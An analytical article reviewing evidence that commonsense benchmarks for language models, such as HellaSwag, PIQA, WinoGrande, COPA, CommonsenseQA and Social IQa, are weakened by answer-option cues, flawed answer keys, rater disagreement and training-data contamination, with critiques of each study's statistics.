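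| Model | Accuracy with context | Accuracy without context | Same answer both times | Expected if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 46% | 37% | 71% | 28% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 62% | 47% | 69% | 36% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, log-likelihood | 84% | 62% | 71% | 54% |
| OLMo 2 32B, log-likelihood | 87% | 65% | 74% | 58% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, written answer | 92% | 70% | 70% | 65% |
| OLMo 2 32B, written answer | 86% | 50% | 50% | 45% |

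Across all the models, an average of about 68% of the answers stayed the same. For the small models, this is strong evidence that the context often made no difference. Llama 3.2 1B gave the same wrong answer on 26% of the items, compared with the roughly 7% expected if its two sets of answers were unrelated. Chizhov and colleagues also take the repeated wrong answers as a sign that contamination is not the main cause, since a model that had memorized the answers would have got these items right.

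The same percentage means less for the 32-billion-parameter models when they wrote out their answers, because their choices with and without the situation matched only about five percentage points more often than unrelated answers would. These models evidently changed many of their choices when they could see the situation. Even without it, they answered 50% to 70% of the items correctly, far above the 25% expected from guessing.

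All ten models solved the same 18% of items without the context. If their errors had been unrelated, all ten would have solved only about four of the same items, instead of roughly 1,800. The endings must therefore contain features that different models all respond to. There were also items that no model solved without the context, and these made up a quarter of the set.

One such feature may be implausible distractors. In the 2026 revision, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash labeled 85.1% of the items as having them. In the 2025 version, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet marked one or more distractors as nonsensical in 84.5% of the items. The two figures are close, but the revision's human annotators agreed poorly about which items deserved the label (their alpha was −0.24, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance), so the 85% is best treated as a rough estimate.

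An implausible distractor also doesn't necessarily give the answer away. In one item, a man is sitting on a roof, and in one of the wrong endings he is holding a Rubik's cube. That is strange only because he is on a roof and the activity is removing shingles, so a model needs the context to reject the ending.

Length is another possible cue. Llama 3.2 1B answered 72% of items correctly when the right ending was the longest, and 59% when a wrong ending was the longest.

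Chizhov and colleagues conclude that HellaSwag does not accurately measure commonsense reasoning and that people should not use it in its current state. The first conclusion seems right, at least for small models. The evidence does not support the second for developers who only want to check whether a small model has become better at continuing ordinary English text. They can still use HellaSwag for that, as long as they don't describe the result as a measure of common sense.

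### Why the filtered version disappeared

The 2025 version of the audit offered GoldenSwag, a subset of 1,525 HellaSwag items, as a remedy. The team removed items with ungrammatical or nonsensical text, doubtful answers or large differences in length between the options. They then removed every remaining item that at least seven of the ten models had solved without the context. About 98% of the items left came from WikiHow, so GoldenSwag contains almost none of the video captions.

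The 2026 revision no longer includes GoldenSwag and treats filtering as a doubtful remedy, although the early results looked good. After filtering, the small models scored below chance without the context, and the larger models did better than before on complete items.

The below-chance score in the first result follows from how the items were selected. If a team removes the items that certain models solve without the context and then tests the same models again, their scores have to fall. The remaining endings might still contain other cues that a different model would respond to. A fairer check would filter with some models and test with others.

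### The same test on PIQA and WinoGrande

The revised audit extends the comparison to other benchmarks under the name BenCheck. These are its results for Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google:

| Benchmark | With context | Without context | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 79.2% | 64.6% | 14.6 |
| PIQA | 86.4% | 77.1% | 9.3 |
| Global PIQA, English | 84.6% | 79.7% | 4.9 |
| WinoGrande | 58.9% | 49.8% | 9.1 |

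HellaSwag and PIQA depend on their contexts to about the same degree once scores are corrected for guessing. Without the context, the corrected score falls from 0.72 to 0.53 on HellaSwag and from 0.73 to 0.54 on PIQA, so about three quarters of it remains on each test. The uncorrected scores make HellaSwag appear more dependent on context only because the two tests have different chance levels.

If a model picks the correct PIQA solution without seeing the goal, a cue like those in Story Cloze is a less likely explanation than the fact that many of the wrong solutions are bad ideas whatever the goal. PIQA keeps the two solutions similar in length and vocabulary. In the item about making an outdoor pillow, one solution involves blowing into a trash bag and the other blowing into a tin can, and it is clear without the goal that only the bag will inflate. A model that rejects the tin can for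 this reason is using the kind of knowledge PIQA is meant to test, but it isn't using that knowledge to decide which solution suits the goal.

The 4.9-point difference on English Global PIQA is the smallest in the table, but it is imprecise because that benchmark has only about a hundred items per part for each language variety. Still, having experts write the items by hand clearly did not prevent the problem.

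On WinoGrande, Gemma scored at chance level without the context. The options are only two names or nouns, which give a model very little information. But Gemma also scored only 58.9% with the context. Gu and colleagues measured 76.2% for the smaller Llama 3 8B with worked examples in the prompt, so Gemma's low score may reflect how the team ran the test more than the model's knowledge.

### Guessing the missing question

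A model may also beat chance without the context by inferring what the context was. Someone who sees only the sock and hammer options from the COPA item might guess that something has happened to the man's foot, and then choose the hammer. This inference is reasonable, and it depends on knowing that a dropped hammer can injure a foot.

Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, tested whether language models can choose the right answer without seeing the question. They gave four open models only the answer options from HellaSwag, ARC-Challenge and MMLU, after 5 to 25 solved examples in the same format. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the model clearly beat the score for always choosing the most common answer letter. The highest accuracy was 58.5%, for Llama 2 70B on HellaSwag. Larger models tended to do better, so this problem may grow as models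 improve.

The team then examined three explanations. To check for memorization, they removed everything that distinguished the options, for example by putting the right answer in all four places. Only a model that remembered the letter from the answer key could then do well, and no model did much better than the baseline. This test doesn't rule out other kinds of memory, such as recognizing the text of a right answer.

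Next, they had the models judge each option separately as true or false. On ARC-Challenge and MMLU, the models scored lower this way than when they saw all the options together, so they must have gained something from comparing options. If three options are odd numbers and one is even, for example, the even one stands out. On HellaSwag, two of the models did better when they judged one ending at a time, as one would expect if an ending can sound right or wrong on its own.

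Finally, the models wrote a question that would fit the options and then answered it. This worked about as well as answering from the options directly, and nearly always better than answering an unrelated question. The team read 50 of Llama's correct results on ARC-Challenge. In 43 of them, one of the options answered Llama's question, and in 18 of those the question meant the same as the original. Among 50 incorrect results, none of the invented questions matched.

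Balepur and colleagues conclude that models can sometimes recover the missing question, but that this doesn't fully explain their success. They didn't check how often models do this on HellaSwag, where the contexts are long and hard to compare. Science questions are probably easier to guess from their answers than everyday situations, so the 42% shouldn't be applied to commonsense benchmarks.

### From a solvable item to a model's method

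If a model beats chance without the context, some items can be solved without it, but the model may still use the context when it has one. A person could also pick many of Story Cloze's right endings by style, but would have no reason to after reading the story. Similarly, RoBERTa reached 59.6% on COPA from the options alone, yet it did slightly better on complete items after training had made the cues in the options useless.

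A tester can check this more directly by keeping the options and changing the context, as Balanced COPA does. In the Story Cloze item about Jim's credit card, the tester could change the fourth sentence to say that Jim still wants a new television and has reached his spending limit, which makes opening another card the better ending. A model that still chooses the repayment plan is probably responding to the ending instead of the story. Writing a hundred such changes takes some effort, but it provides evidence that testers can't get by deleting the context.

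A benchmark can still be flawed even if models score at chance without the context. The test finds only cues within the options, because deleting the context also deletes any association between the context and the options. The 2011 PMI system relied entirely on such associations, so it would have had none to count without the premise. Researchers can reveal these shortcuts by swapping names, as Trichelair and colleagues did with Winograd schemas, or by replacing a telling word with a less familiar one.

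## Checking the answer key against people

When a model's answer differs from the key, the key may be wrong. The usual evidence that a key is sound is how well people score against it. People score 100% on Story Cloze and about 99% on COPA, but 88.9% on CommonsenseQA. CommonsenseQA may well be harder for people, but it also includes items that would have been excluded from the other two benchmarks.

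### How selection shapes a human score

Story Cloze kept an item only if all three raters accepted it. CommonsenseQA kept a question if at least one of two checkers picked the intended answer. To see the effect of such rules, suppose workers have written 1,000 items. A person picks the keyed answer 98% of the time on 800 clear items, but only 50% of the time on the other 200, which are doubtful.

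| Rule for keeping an item | Clear items left | Doubtful items left | One person's accuracy on what is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 800 | 200 | 88.4% |
| At least one of two checkers picks the keyed answer | 800 | 150 | 90.4% |
| Both checkers pick it | 768 | 50 | 95.1% |
| All three of three checkers pick it | 753 | 25 | 96.5% |

Every row uses the same people and original items, but the strictest rule gives a score six points higher than CommonsenseQA's rule.

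Selection mattered far more for Story Cloze, whose team discarded most of the written items, than for COPA, whose creators replaced only 26. Even if people had got half of those 26 wrong, keeping them would have lowered the human score by just 1.3 points, so COPA's high score must come mostly from careful writing.

Nobody has measured how a stricter rule would have changed CommonsenseQA, but it would probably have removed some items. One question asks where you may be if you're buying pork chops at a corner shop. The keyed answer is "iowa", and "town" counts as wrong, though it seems a reasonable answer. Talmor and colleagues analysed 100 items and found that 31 had options that differed in their level of detail. BERT-large answered only 35.4% of that group correctly.

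Voting, which produced the 88.9%, changes human scores too. If five people each independently have an 80% chance of picking the keyed answer to a two-option item, their majority will pick it 94% of the time. If each has only a 40% chance, the majority will pick it 32% of the time. So voting raises the score on items where most people favour the keyed answer and lowers it on the others. The average individual's score is a better comparison for a model that answers each item once, but benchmark papers often leave it out.

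### How far disagreement moves a score

In *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning*, Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues (2024) tried to measure the effect of disagreement directly. They took the term "noise" from a 2021 book by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, who use it for variation in judgements that ought to be identical.

Their audit covers two benchmarks outside the main group described here. For TG-CSR, six people (three doctoral students and three of the researchers) answered questions about four situations. In one, Fred and Linda are going camping, and one question is how long it takes to set up a small tent. For ComVE, 244 crowd workers judged 2,000 short sentences, such as "He drinks milk", as plausible or implausible, with five workers per sentence.

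The audit separates two kinds of noise. Level noise is the standard deviation of the raters' average answers. If three raters call 50%, 55% and 60% of the same sentences plausible, the level noise is about 4 percentage points. Level noise was between 2 and 5 points on the true-or-false version of TG-CSR. When people rated each answer on a four-point scale instead, it was higher in three of the four situations and reached 16 points in one.

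Pattern noise, which comes from particular items that divide people, was much larger. Kejriwal and colleagues devised a measure for it that takes the standard deviation of the answers to each item, and then the standard deviation of those results. This measure is awkward because it would be zero if raters split three to two on every item.

A plain count of split votes is easier to interpret. The table gives the count for ComVE, along with ChatGPT's accuracy on 100 sentences from each row.

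| Vote among five workers | Sentences | ChatGPT, scored against the workers' majority | ChatGPT, scored against the original key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five to none | 1,249 | 95% | 95% |
| Four to one | 497 | 90% | 86% |
| Three to two | 254 | 70% | 76% |

Kejriwal and colleagues conclude that noise can move ChatGPT's score by more than 4% and a person's by almost 10%. Both figures call for some caution. Switching keys moves ChatGPT's score by 4 points in the second row and 6 in the third, but in opposite directions, so the changes nearly cancel in the total. With the rows weighted by their number of sentences, ChatGPT scores about 90.6% against the workers' majority and 90.3% against the original key.

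The figure for people is based largely on confidence intervals. Kejriwal and colleagues scored each rater against the most common answer of the others and found intervals of about 3 to 5 points either way on TG-CSR. But a person who scores 90% on 300 items has a margin of error of 3.4 points even if the answer key has no errors. Much of what the audit attributes to noise is therefore ordinary sampling error.

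The split votes may also make ComVE's answer key look less reliable than it is. The original task shows two similar sentences and asks which is more plausible, but the workers saw one sentence at a time. They split on "A dog plays volleyball", but might easily have judged it the less plausible sentence if they had seen it beside a sensible alternative.

The drop from 95% to 70% does hold up. ChatGPT's errors were concentrated on the sentences people disagreed about, and careless workers don't seem to explain the disagreement. When Kejriwal and colleagues left out workers who had judged few sentences, level noise fell but pattern noise stayed about the same. They recommend that benchmark makers release every rater's answer along with the final key, which would let anyone report accuracy separately for clear and disputed items. I think benchmark makers should do this, since it would take little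 work when they have usually collected the answers already.

### Doubtful items in CommonsenseQA and Social IQa

Ernest Davis surveyed commonsense benchmarks in 2023. According to a summary by Kejriwal and colleagues, his criticisms include incorrect or inconsistent data and reliance on a single answer key from people who may contradict one another. Davis also notes that human performance isn't always a relevant standard, for example when the task is to write captions for images.

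One way to find doubtful items is to have people rate each option separately instead of choosing among them. In one CommonsenseQA question, about someone crossing a river with wet feet and a dry body, the keyed answer is "valley" and the distractors include "bank". If people gave "bank" an average plausibility of 3.8 out of 5 and "valley" 3.1 (invented ratings), the item would be worth rechecking.

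Palta and colleagues (2024) compared the answer key with people's ratings of the answer options for 250 questions from CommonsenseQA and Social IQa. *Garbage In, Reasoning Out?*, a later audit by Mousavi, Cecchinato and colleagues (2025), reports that the highest-rated option was not the keyed answer in over 22% of the questions in that study. Many of these mismatched questions were ambiguous or had options that didn't fit the question. Language models had low accuracy on them, and their scores varied widely.

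People's majority vote matches the key on 88.9% of CommonsenseQA questions and 84.4% of Social IQa items. If 22% of the answers were wrong, someone who always chose the best option would score only about 78%, so the 22% should not be read as the share of wrong answers. Apparently people often pick the keyed answer when they see all the options together, even if another option looks better in isolation. With 250 questions, the 22% also has a margin of error of about five points.

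Mousavi and colleagues went through the whole Social IQa development set. Two researchers reviewed each of the 1,954 items under the supervision of a third, and together they marked 576 (29.5%) as flawed:

- 85 had structural flaws, such as duplicate questions, repeated options or broken grammar.
- 361 had semantic flaws. Some gave an action to the wrong person or got the order of events wrong, and others were so vague that several options were equally good.
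- 130 had pragmatic flaws, meaning that the answers didn't fit how people normally feel or behave.

The remaining 1,378 items form a filtered version of the set. The next table gives each model's accuracy before and after filtering. The figures come from the 2025 preprint of the audit, which Mousavi and colleagues published as a conference paper in 2026. The last column is the difference between the other two and could be off by about three points because of rounding.

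| Model | All 1,954 items | 1,378 items kept | 576 items removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 56% | 63% | about 39% |
| GPT-3.5 | 71% | 80% | about 49% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 71% | 79% | about 52% |
| GPT-4 | 81% | 90% | about 59% |
| o1-preview | 80% | 92% | about 51% |

The removed items make up less than a third of the set but account for about 63% of GPT-4's errors and 72% of o1-preview's. An unfiltered Social IQa score is therefore a rather poor guide to what a strong model gets wrong. Filtering also put o1-preview ahead of GPT-4, but the gaps before and after are too small for either order to be certain.

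There are two reasons not to take the filtered scores at face value. First, Mousavi and colleagues used the models' answers as clues to where the benchmark might be faulty. If reviewers look harder at items that models get wrong, they will remove more of those items, and scores will rise whether or not the items were bad. Second, Mousavi and colleagues say o1-preview's 92% is higher than human accuracy, but the 87% they cite for people comes from the unfiltered set, and people would presumably do better on the filtered items too.

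Writing questions by program doesn't guarantee a correct key either. The same audit covered ToMi, a benchmark of generated short stories about people moving objects, with questions about who believes what. The key was wrong for 50 of 600 generated questions. In about 30% of the responses marked as errors, the model had named the right room, but the key required the container inside it.

### Checking a key in practice

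A tester can check an answer key without reviewing thousands of items. Stanford AI Lab describes a procedure in which a language model first flags questions that may be faulty, and experts then review its judgements. This can uncover ambiguous questions and wrong keys on benchmarks where the best models are nearly perfect, because those models leave only a few wrong answers to check. The lab tried its methods for finding faulty questions on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems in which human reviewers had found 88 of 997 questions invalid.

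For a commonsense benchmark, the following version avoids the circularity in the Social IQa audit:

1. Take all the items the model got wrong and an equal number, chosen at random, of those it got right.
2. Mix them, and have at least five people answer them without seeing the key or the model's answer.
3. Compare the share of disputed items in the two groups, and scale up the second group to estimate the number in the whole benchmark.

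Suppose a model gets 120 of 1,200 items wrong. People check the answer key for those 120 items and for a sample of 120 that the model got right. They dispute the key on 60 of the items the model got wrong and 6 of those it got right. At the same rate, they would dispute about 54 of all 1,080 items the model got right, so the benchmark has about 114 disputed items, or 9.5%. Checking only the model's errors would have found 60, or 5%.

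The estimate also gives a rough upper limit for an honest score. If a share w of the items have a wrong key and a share t have two equally good answers, a model that always picks a best answer can expect to score:

1 − w − t/2

If 4% of the keys are wrong and 6% of the items have two equally good answers, a model that reasons correctly and guesses on the ties would score about 93%. A model that scores well above that has probably learned the key's mistakes, either from the training items or through contamination.

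### When people disagree about what is obvious

All these repairs rest on the assumption that each question has an answer most people would accept, and that this answer is missing from the key. Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025) question this assumption in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*. They argue that people differ considerably in what they find self-evident, so a high benchmark score may show only that a model agrees with the benchmark's designers.

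They used 4,407 statements from sources such as ConceptNet, ATOMIC, news reports, campaign emails and books of aphorisms. In 2022, 2,046 people had each answered two questions about 50 of them: whether they agreed with the statement, and whether they thought most other people would. Nguyen and colleagues put the same two questions to 35 language models, for every statement. They then calculated three scores:

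consensus = share of statements on which the respondent's own view matches the human majority

awareness = share of statements on which the respondent correctly predicts the human majority

commonsensicality = √(consensus × awareness)

The last of these is a geometric mean. A respondent with a consensus of 0.81 and an awareness of 0.64 gets √(0.81 × 0.64) = 0.72. An ordinary average would be almost the same here, but the geometric mean falls further below it when the two scores are far apart. For scores of 1.00 and 0.25, the geometric mean is 0.50 and the ordinary average is 0.625.

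One statement is that eighty percent of success is showing up, and 12 of the 21 people who rated it agreed. Claude 3 Opus disagreed but predicted that most people would agree, so it lost credit for consensus and gained credit for awareness.

| Respondent | Consensus | Awareness | Commonsensicality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x22B (2024) | 80.7% | 84.0% | 82.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, April 2024 version | 78.0% | 83.3% | 80.6% |
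| Flan-T5-XXL (2022) | 79.9% | 80.9% | 80.4% |
| Median person | | | 79.4% |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 71.9% | 79.6% | 75.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus (2024) | 73.4% | 77.4% | 75.4% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 72.5% | 77.9% | 75.2% |

When Nguyen and colleagues compared each model with each person on the 50 statements that person had rated, 25 of the 35 models fell below the human median. The best model, Mixtral 8x22B, scored higher than 64.5% of the people. Flan-T5-XXL, a fairly small model from 2022, did better than GPT-5.

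That last result casts doubt on what the score measures. Of the 4,407 statements, 2,805 are opinions and 709 are aphorisms. One statement, taken from the campaign emails, is that "we should sign up for the mailing list", and a model can disagree with it without lacking common sense. GPT-5 predicted the majority view nearly eight points more often than it shared it, so some of its low score reflects disagreement with majority views it had correctly predicted. Nguyen and colleagues found that almost all the models scored higher on statements of fact and statements about the physical world.

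The majority view is also unreliable where opinion is almost evenly divided. With 12 of 21 people in favour, the margin of error is about 21 percentage points either way, and another 21 people could easily have rejected the statement about showing up. The raters were nearly all Americans recruited through one website, and about twice as many were Democrats as Republicans, which matters for statements from campaign emails.

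People have a further advantage because their own votes help to form the majority. Nguyen and colleagues tested counting the model's vote too. Scores rose by one to two points, and the ranking barely changed. Judging by the overall scores, one more model, an earlier version of GPT-4 Turbo, would move above the human median.

All the models except GPT-5 date from mid-2024 or earlier, and Nguyen and colleagues told GPT-5 to answer without any explanation or reasoning. The finding that most models fall below the median person therefore applies to this group and can't be extended to the models of late 2026.

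The general point about disagreement still holds despite these criticisms, but disagreement affects some benchmarks much more than others. People who disagree about whether a statement is true can still choose the same answer from two options, because they only need to rank the options in the same order. A cautious person might reject the claim that a man who loses his balance on a ladder will fall off, but will still choose "He fell off the ladder" over "He climbed up the ladder".

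There is good evidence that people agree on the answers to COPA. Its original raters rarely disagreed, and neither did the XCOPA translators years later, so variation between people can't explain a model's score of 70% on items like these. Such variation could well explain part of the gap between 85% and 95% on Social IQa, where the questions are about feelings and motives.

A benchmark that achieves this near-total agreement by keeping only undisputed items leaves out everyday matters on which communities differ, such as how soon to repay a favour. For a model that has to deal with such matters, a better key would record what share of the people concerned chose each option, and the tester would compare the model's probabilities with those shares.

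## Checking whether a high score carries over to reworded questions and other tasks

A model that has seen a benchmark's answers during training can repeat them without any common sense. Researchers call the presence of benchmark items in training data contamination. COPA has little protection against it, because its 500 test items and their answers have been free to download for over a decade. On the benchmark's page, Gordon relies on competitors to behave ethically and warns that misconduct "can ruin your career, so obey the rules". This may deter people from cheating, but it doesn't prevent programs that gather web pages as training text from collecting the answers.

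### Searching training text for benchmark items

The most direct check is to search the training text for each test item. The search flags an item if it shares a long enough sequence of words with the text, often 13 words. The tester then compares the model's accuracy on all items with its accuracy on the unflagged items.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, reports a check of this kind. It flagged 29% of PIQA's items. Accuracy was three points lower on the unflagged items than on the whole set, so GPT-3 must have scored about ten points higher on the flagged items than on the unflagged ones. It can't have memorized the answers, because PIQA's test set came out after OpenAI had put together the training text, and its answers were private. The training text did contain some of the web pages that PIQA's writers had used, but learning about household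 repairs from those pages is arguably fair.

*Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021), which describes Google's FLAN model, includes COPA in a similar check. The check flagged nine of the 100 validation items. FLAN scored 88.0% on all 100 and 87.9% on the 91 clean ones. This is weak reassurance, because if FLAN had memorized all nine flagged answers and still scored 88.0% overall, its score on the clean items would have been 86.8%, only about one point lower. The check also didn't cover the 500 test items.

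*An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) searched the web, rather than one model's training text, for benchmark items. The table gives the share of items each search flagged.

| Benchmark | GPT-3's training text | FLAN's training text | The web, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | | 9% | |
| PIQA | 29% | 51% | |
| HellaSwag | | 34% | 12.4% |
| CommonsenseQA | | | 1.6% |
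| WinoGrande | | 0.2% | 1.1% |

HellaSwag and PIQA have high overlap rates because their makers started from web pages, whereas people wrote the CommonsenseQA and WinoGrande questions from scratch. The rates also depend on the method used to measure overlap. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) looked for the longest stretch of text that each item shares with one set of training data, and found little overlap for HellaSwag, PIQA, Social IQa or WinoGrande.

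A low overlap rate with one collection of text doesn't guarantee a low rate with another. *One Offset, Many Models* (2026) reports that 24% of WinoGrande's evaluation items share a 13-word sequence with a public collection of training examples for decision-making models. One possible reason is that WinoGrande's sentences come in nearly identical pairs. If one sentence of a pair is in the training examples, a search will flag the other too, even though the two usually have opposite answers.

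Searches for exact wording also miss many items. Most COPA sentences are shorter than 13 words, so a 13-word search can find an item only where its premise and an option appear side by side. It can't find reworded items. The study *soft contamination* searched the training data of the Olmo 3 models for text with the same meaning as benchmark items. It found equivalents for 76% of the test problems from CodeForces and all of those from MBPP, two sets of programming tasks. In controlled experiments, training on such equivalents raised scores by up to 22 points. The effect may differ for everyday questions, but finding no exact match doesn't prove that a model has never seen a reworded version of an item.

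### Familiar words without leaked items

A model may also benefit from training text that merely resembles a benchmark. Chung and Kim (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Not That Out of Distribution*, measured this resemblance by comparing how often each word occurs in the two:

cross-entropy = −Σ P(w in the benchmark) × log P(w in the training text)

The sum covers every word w in the benchmark, and a lower value means a closer match. Suppose 90% of the words in a benchmark are "spoon" and 10% are "theorem". Using natural logarithms, the cross-entropy is 0.36 for training text with 80% "spoon" and 20% "theorem", and 1.47 for training text with 20% "spoon" and 80% "theorem".

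Chung and Kim trained models with 400 million to 3.4 billion parameters from scratch on different collections of web text. These are their results for a model with 1.3 billion parameters:

| Training text | HellaSwag cross-entropy | HellaSwag accuracy | ARC-Easy cross-entropy | ARC-Easy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 11.20 | 40.2% | 11.19 | 65.9% |
| DCLM | 11.06 | 40.8% | 11.55 | 63.2% |
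| C4 | 11.04 | 41.3% | 11.65 | 54.6% |

Scores on both benchmarks were higher when the match was closer. FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational pages, was best for the science questions of ARC-Easy and worst for HellaSwag. The collections ranked in the same order on PIQA as on HellaSwag. Nearly every benchmark word appeared in all the collections, so the difference was in how often the words appeared.

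Chung and Kim conclude that benchmark scores often reflect this similarity more than any general ability. But the evidence also fits a more ordinary explanation, which is that text that often mentions frying pans contains more facts about them, and a model trained on it would learn those facts too. The effect is small for the commonsense benchmarks, at about one point on HellaSwag in the table, compared with 11 on ARC-Easy. It is a reason not to treat HellaSwag as a test of unfamiliar situations, but it is not evidence of leaked answers.

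### What leaked items do to a score

*Gaperon* (2025), a report on a family of French and English models, describes a search for HellaSwag items in the training data of OLMo 2, an open model. For 19% of the items from WikiHow, the data contained the last sentence of the context followed by the right ending. OLMo 2 1B scored 76.7% on these items and 72.4% on WikiHow items overall. Most other models also did better on these items, typically by one to two points, so the items are probably a little easier. Even if leakage caused the whole advantage, it would add only about 0.7 points to OLMo 2's score on the full benchmark.

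Two other checks also found no evidence that contamination explains models' results on HellaSwag. *DataComp-LM* (2024) removed text matching HellaSwag from its training data and retrained a model, and the score did not fall. Chizhov and colleagues' revised HellaSwag audit, *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, tested whether contamination explains why models often give the same answer with and without the context. If it did, the items where this happens should resemble HellaSwag's public training items more closely than the other items do. The audit found no significant difference, although this test would miss a model that had memorized the validation items themselves.

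The Gaperon team also deliberately contaminated its own models by adding test sets from popular benchmarks to the last stage of training. The 8-billion-parameter model's CommonsenseQA accuracy was 41.8% without this step and 71.9% with it. Memorization may not account for the whole difference. Accuracy on CareQA, a medical benchmark that the team had left out of the mix, rose by up to 17 points, so the model had probably become better at multiple-choice questions in general. Accuracy on Story Cloze, which the team had also left out, rose by at most one point.

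When benchmark data made up more than 75% of the training mix, the models memorized it, and their scores collapsed if the test format differed even slightly from the training format. This suggests that asking the same question in different words is a practical way to check for heavy memorization.

### HellaSwag-Pro: seven ways to change a question

*HellaSwag-Pro* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) contains seven variants of each of 1,600 questions in English and Chinese, 11,200 in all. The English questions come from HellaSwag, and the Chinese ones from a new set in the same format. Qwen-Max, an Alibaba model, drafted the variants and people checked them. In one original item, a lady walks to a barbell, bends down and grabs the pole. The right ending is that she lifts the weight over her head.

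| Variant | What the model has to do in the barbell item |
|---|---|
| Problem restatement | Answer the same question with "woman" for "lady" and other synonyms |
| Reverse conversion | Read that she lifts the weight, and choose what happened before |
| Causal inference | Choose the reason she lifts it |
| Sentence ordering | Put the shuffled sentences back in order |
| Scenario refinement | Choose an ending after she has changed her mind about lifting |
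| Negative transformation | Choose what she will not do |
| Critical testing | Recognize that no ending fits, because she has forgotten her gloves and postponed the workout |

Li and colleagues tested 41 models from 2024 and earlier. The table averages the two languages.

| | Original questions | Variants | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.0% | 96.9% | 91.0% |
| GPT-4o | 90.0% | 76.1% | 69.3% |
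| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 90.2% | 73.1% | 66.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 89.2% | 69.6% | 64.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 71.4% | 51.3% | 37.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 69.1% | 45.0% | 31.7% |

Restating the questions plainly hardly lowered accuracy, which is evidence against the idea that models had simply memorized HellaSwag's sentences. For almost all models, more than half of the drop came from negative transformation and scenario refinement. Average accuracy on negative transformation was only 9%, far below the 25% expected from guessing.

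A score so far below chance means that something drew the models towards particular wrong answers, and the barbell item suggests that grammar is a likely cause. After "The lady will not", the keyed answer is "swings and lands in her arms", which is ungrammatical, while one of the distractors, "bend her knees and lift the barbell", continues the sentence correctly. Li and colleagues scored the open models by the log-likelihood of each option, which penalizes bad grammar. In the scenario refinement example, the keyed answer is again that she "swings and lands in her arms", although pulling the barbell forward seems at least as plausible.

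People's high score on the variants suggests that most of the answer keys are correct, but the human figures can't all describe the same items. People who get 96.0% of the originals and 96.9% of the variants right must get both versions right for at least 92.9% of the items, which is more than the reported 91.0%.

By the averages in the table, GPT-4o answered about 77% of variants correctly when it had solved the original question and 68% when it had not. This difference is fairly small, so the form of the question seems to have mattered more than whether the model knew about barbells. Li and colleagues interpret the losses as a sign that models lack a true understanding of the knowledge behind the questions, but if that were the main cause, a model should do much worse on variants of questions it had got wrong.

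The answering method also made a large difference. The open models averaged 44.8% on the variants when scored by log-likelihood and 65.5% when they reasoned in English after three worked examples. The effect of language was less predictable. GPT-4o lost 9 points in Chinese and 18 in English, which is hard to reconcile with Li and colleagues' conclusion that models are most robust in the languages they know best.

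### WinoWhat: WinoGrande in other words

*WinoWhat* rewords the WinoGrande validation items so that the blank comes last. For example, the item about Robert and Samuel could end with "the one with less time to get ready for school was" and then one of the two names. Five language models drafted the rewordings. The team chose the best draft for each item, corrected 433 by hand, and dropped 82 items whose originals were faulty.

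The team also had GPT-4o label each item with the kinds of knowledge it requires. On a sample of 100 items, these labels agreed reasonably well with a person's (kappa 0.64). The team dropped a planned label for causal knowledge because every item qualified.

| Knowledge | Llama 2 70B, original | Llama 2 70B, reworded | Gemma 2 9B, original | Gemma 2 9B, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All items | 78% | 70% | 74% | 68% |
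| Physical | 77% | 73% | 74% | 68% |
| Social | 79% | 68% | 73% | 67% |
| Numerical | 79% | 69% | 75% | 62% |
| Spatial | 75% | 70% | 78% | 69% |
| Temporal | 79% | 74% | 74% | 71% |

All the models did worse on the reworded items, and no kind of knowledge was consistently easier than the rest. Memorization explains little of the drop. Pythia 12B was trained on the Pile, which contains none of the validation items, yet its score fell from 63% to 52%. RedPajama, which imitates the training text of the first Llama models, contains 22 of the items, all quoted in academic papers. The Llama models did not do significantly better on those 22, but with so few items, only a very large advantage would have been detectable.

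The original Winograd schemas have leaked much more widely, with about 58% of them in RedPajama and around 30% in The Pile. After rewording, Llama 2 70B's score fell from 88% to 66% on a sample of 100 schemas and from 79% to 70% on 100 WinoGrande test items. The larger drop on the schemas is consistent with memorization. *An Analysis of Dataset Overlap on Winograd-Style Tasks* (2020) had already found that models generally do better on items that resemble their training text, though it cautions that those items may simply be easier.

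For WinoGrande, a change in the scoring rule is a strong alternative explanation for the drop on reworded items. In the original items, the scored words are the same for both options, but in the reworded items they are the names themselves. If "Robert" is the more common name in the training text, it has an advantage unrelated to the meaning of the sentence. WinoWhat presents the new rule as a better measure of whether a model has followed the sentence. But because the wording and the rule changed together, we can't tell how much of the drop comes from each. Repeating the test with the relative score, which subtracts each name's usual log-likelihood, would help.

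### BrainBench: new questions with a trap

New questions avoid the problem of leaked answers, at least until they have been online for a while. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026), published in March 2026, contains 100 brainteasers, five in each of 20 categories of mistake. In one, you have to return your rental car to an agency just across the street and must decide whether to walk or drive. A model that attends only to the distance will recommend walking, even though you can't return the car without driving it there.

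| Model | Correct answers | Questions right every time |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, extended thinking | 80.3% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.3% | 71% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.3% | 58% |
| GPT-5.4, extended thinking | 74.0% | 64% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.7% | 63% |
| GPT-4o | 39.7% | 27% |

The eight models tested include Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o Mini. Tang reports ten runs per question, but the results include only 300 answers per model, or three per question. With 100 questions, the margin of error is about eight points, so the benchmark can't rank the first five models in the table. All eight were available in March 2026, and stronger models have come out since.

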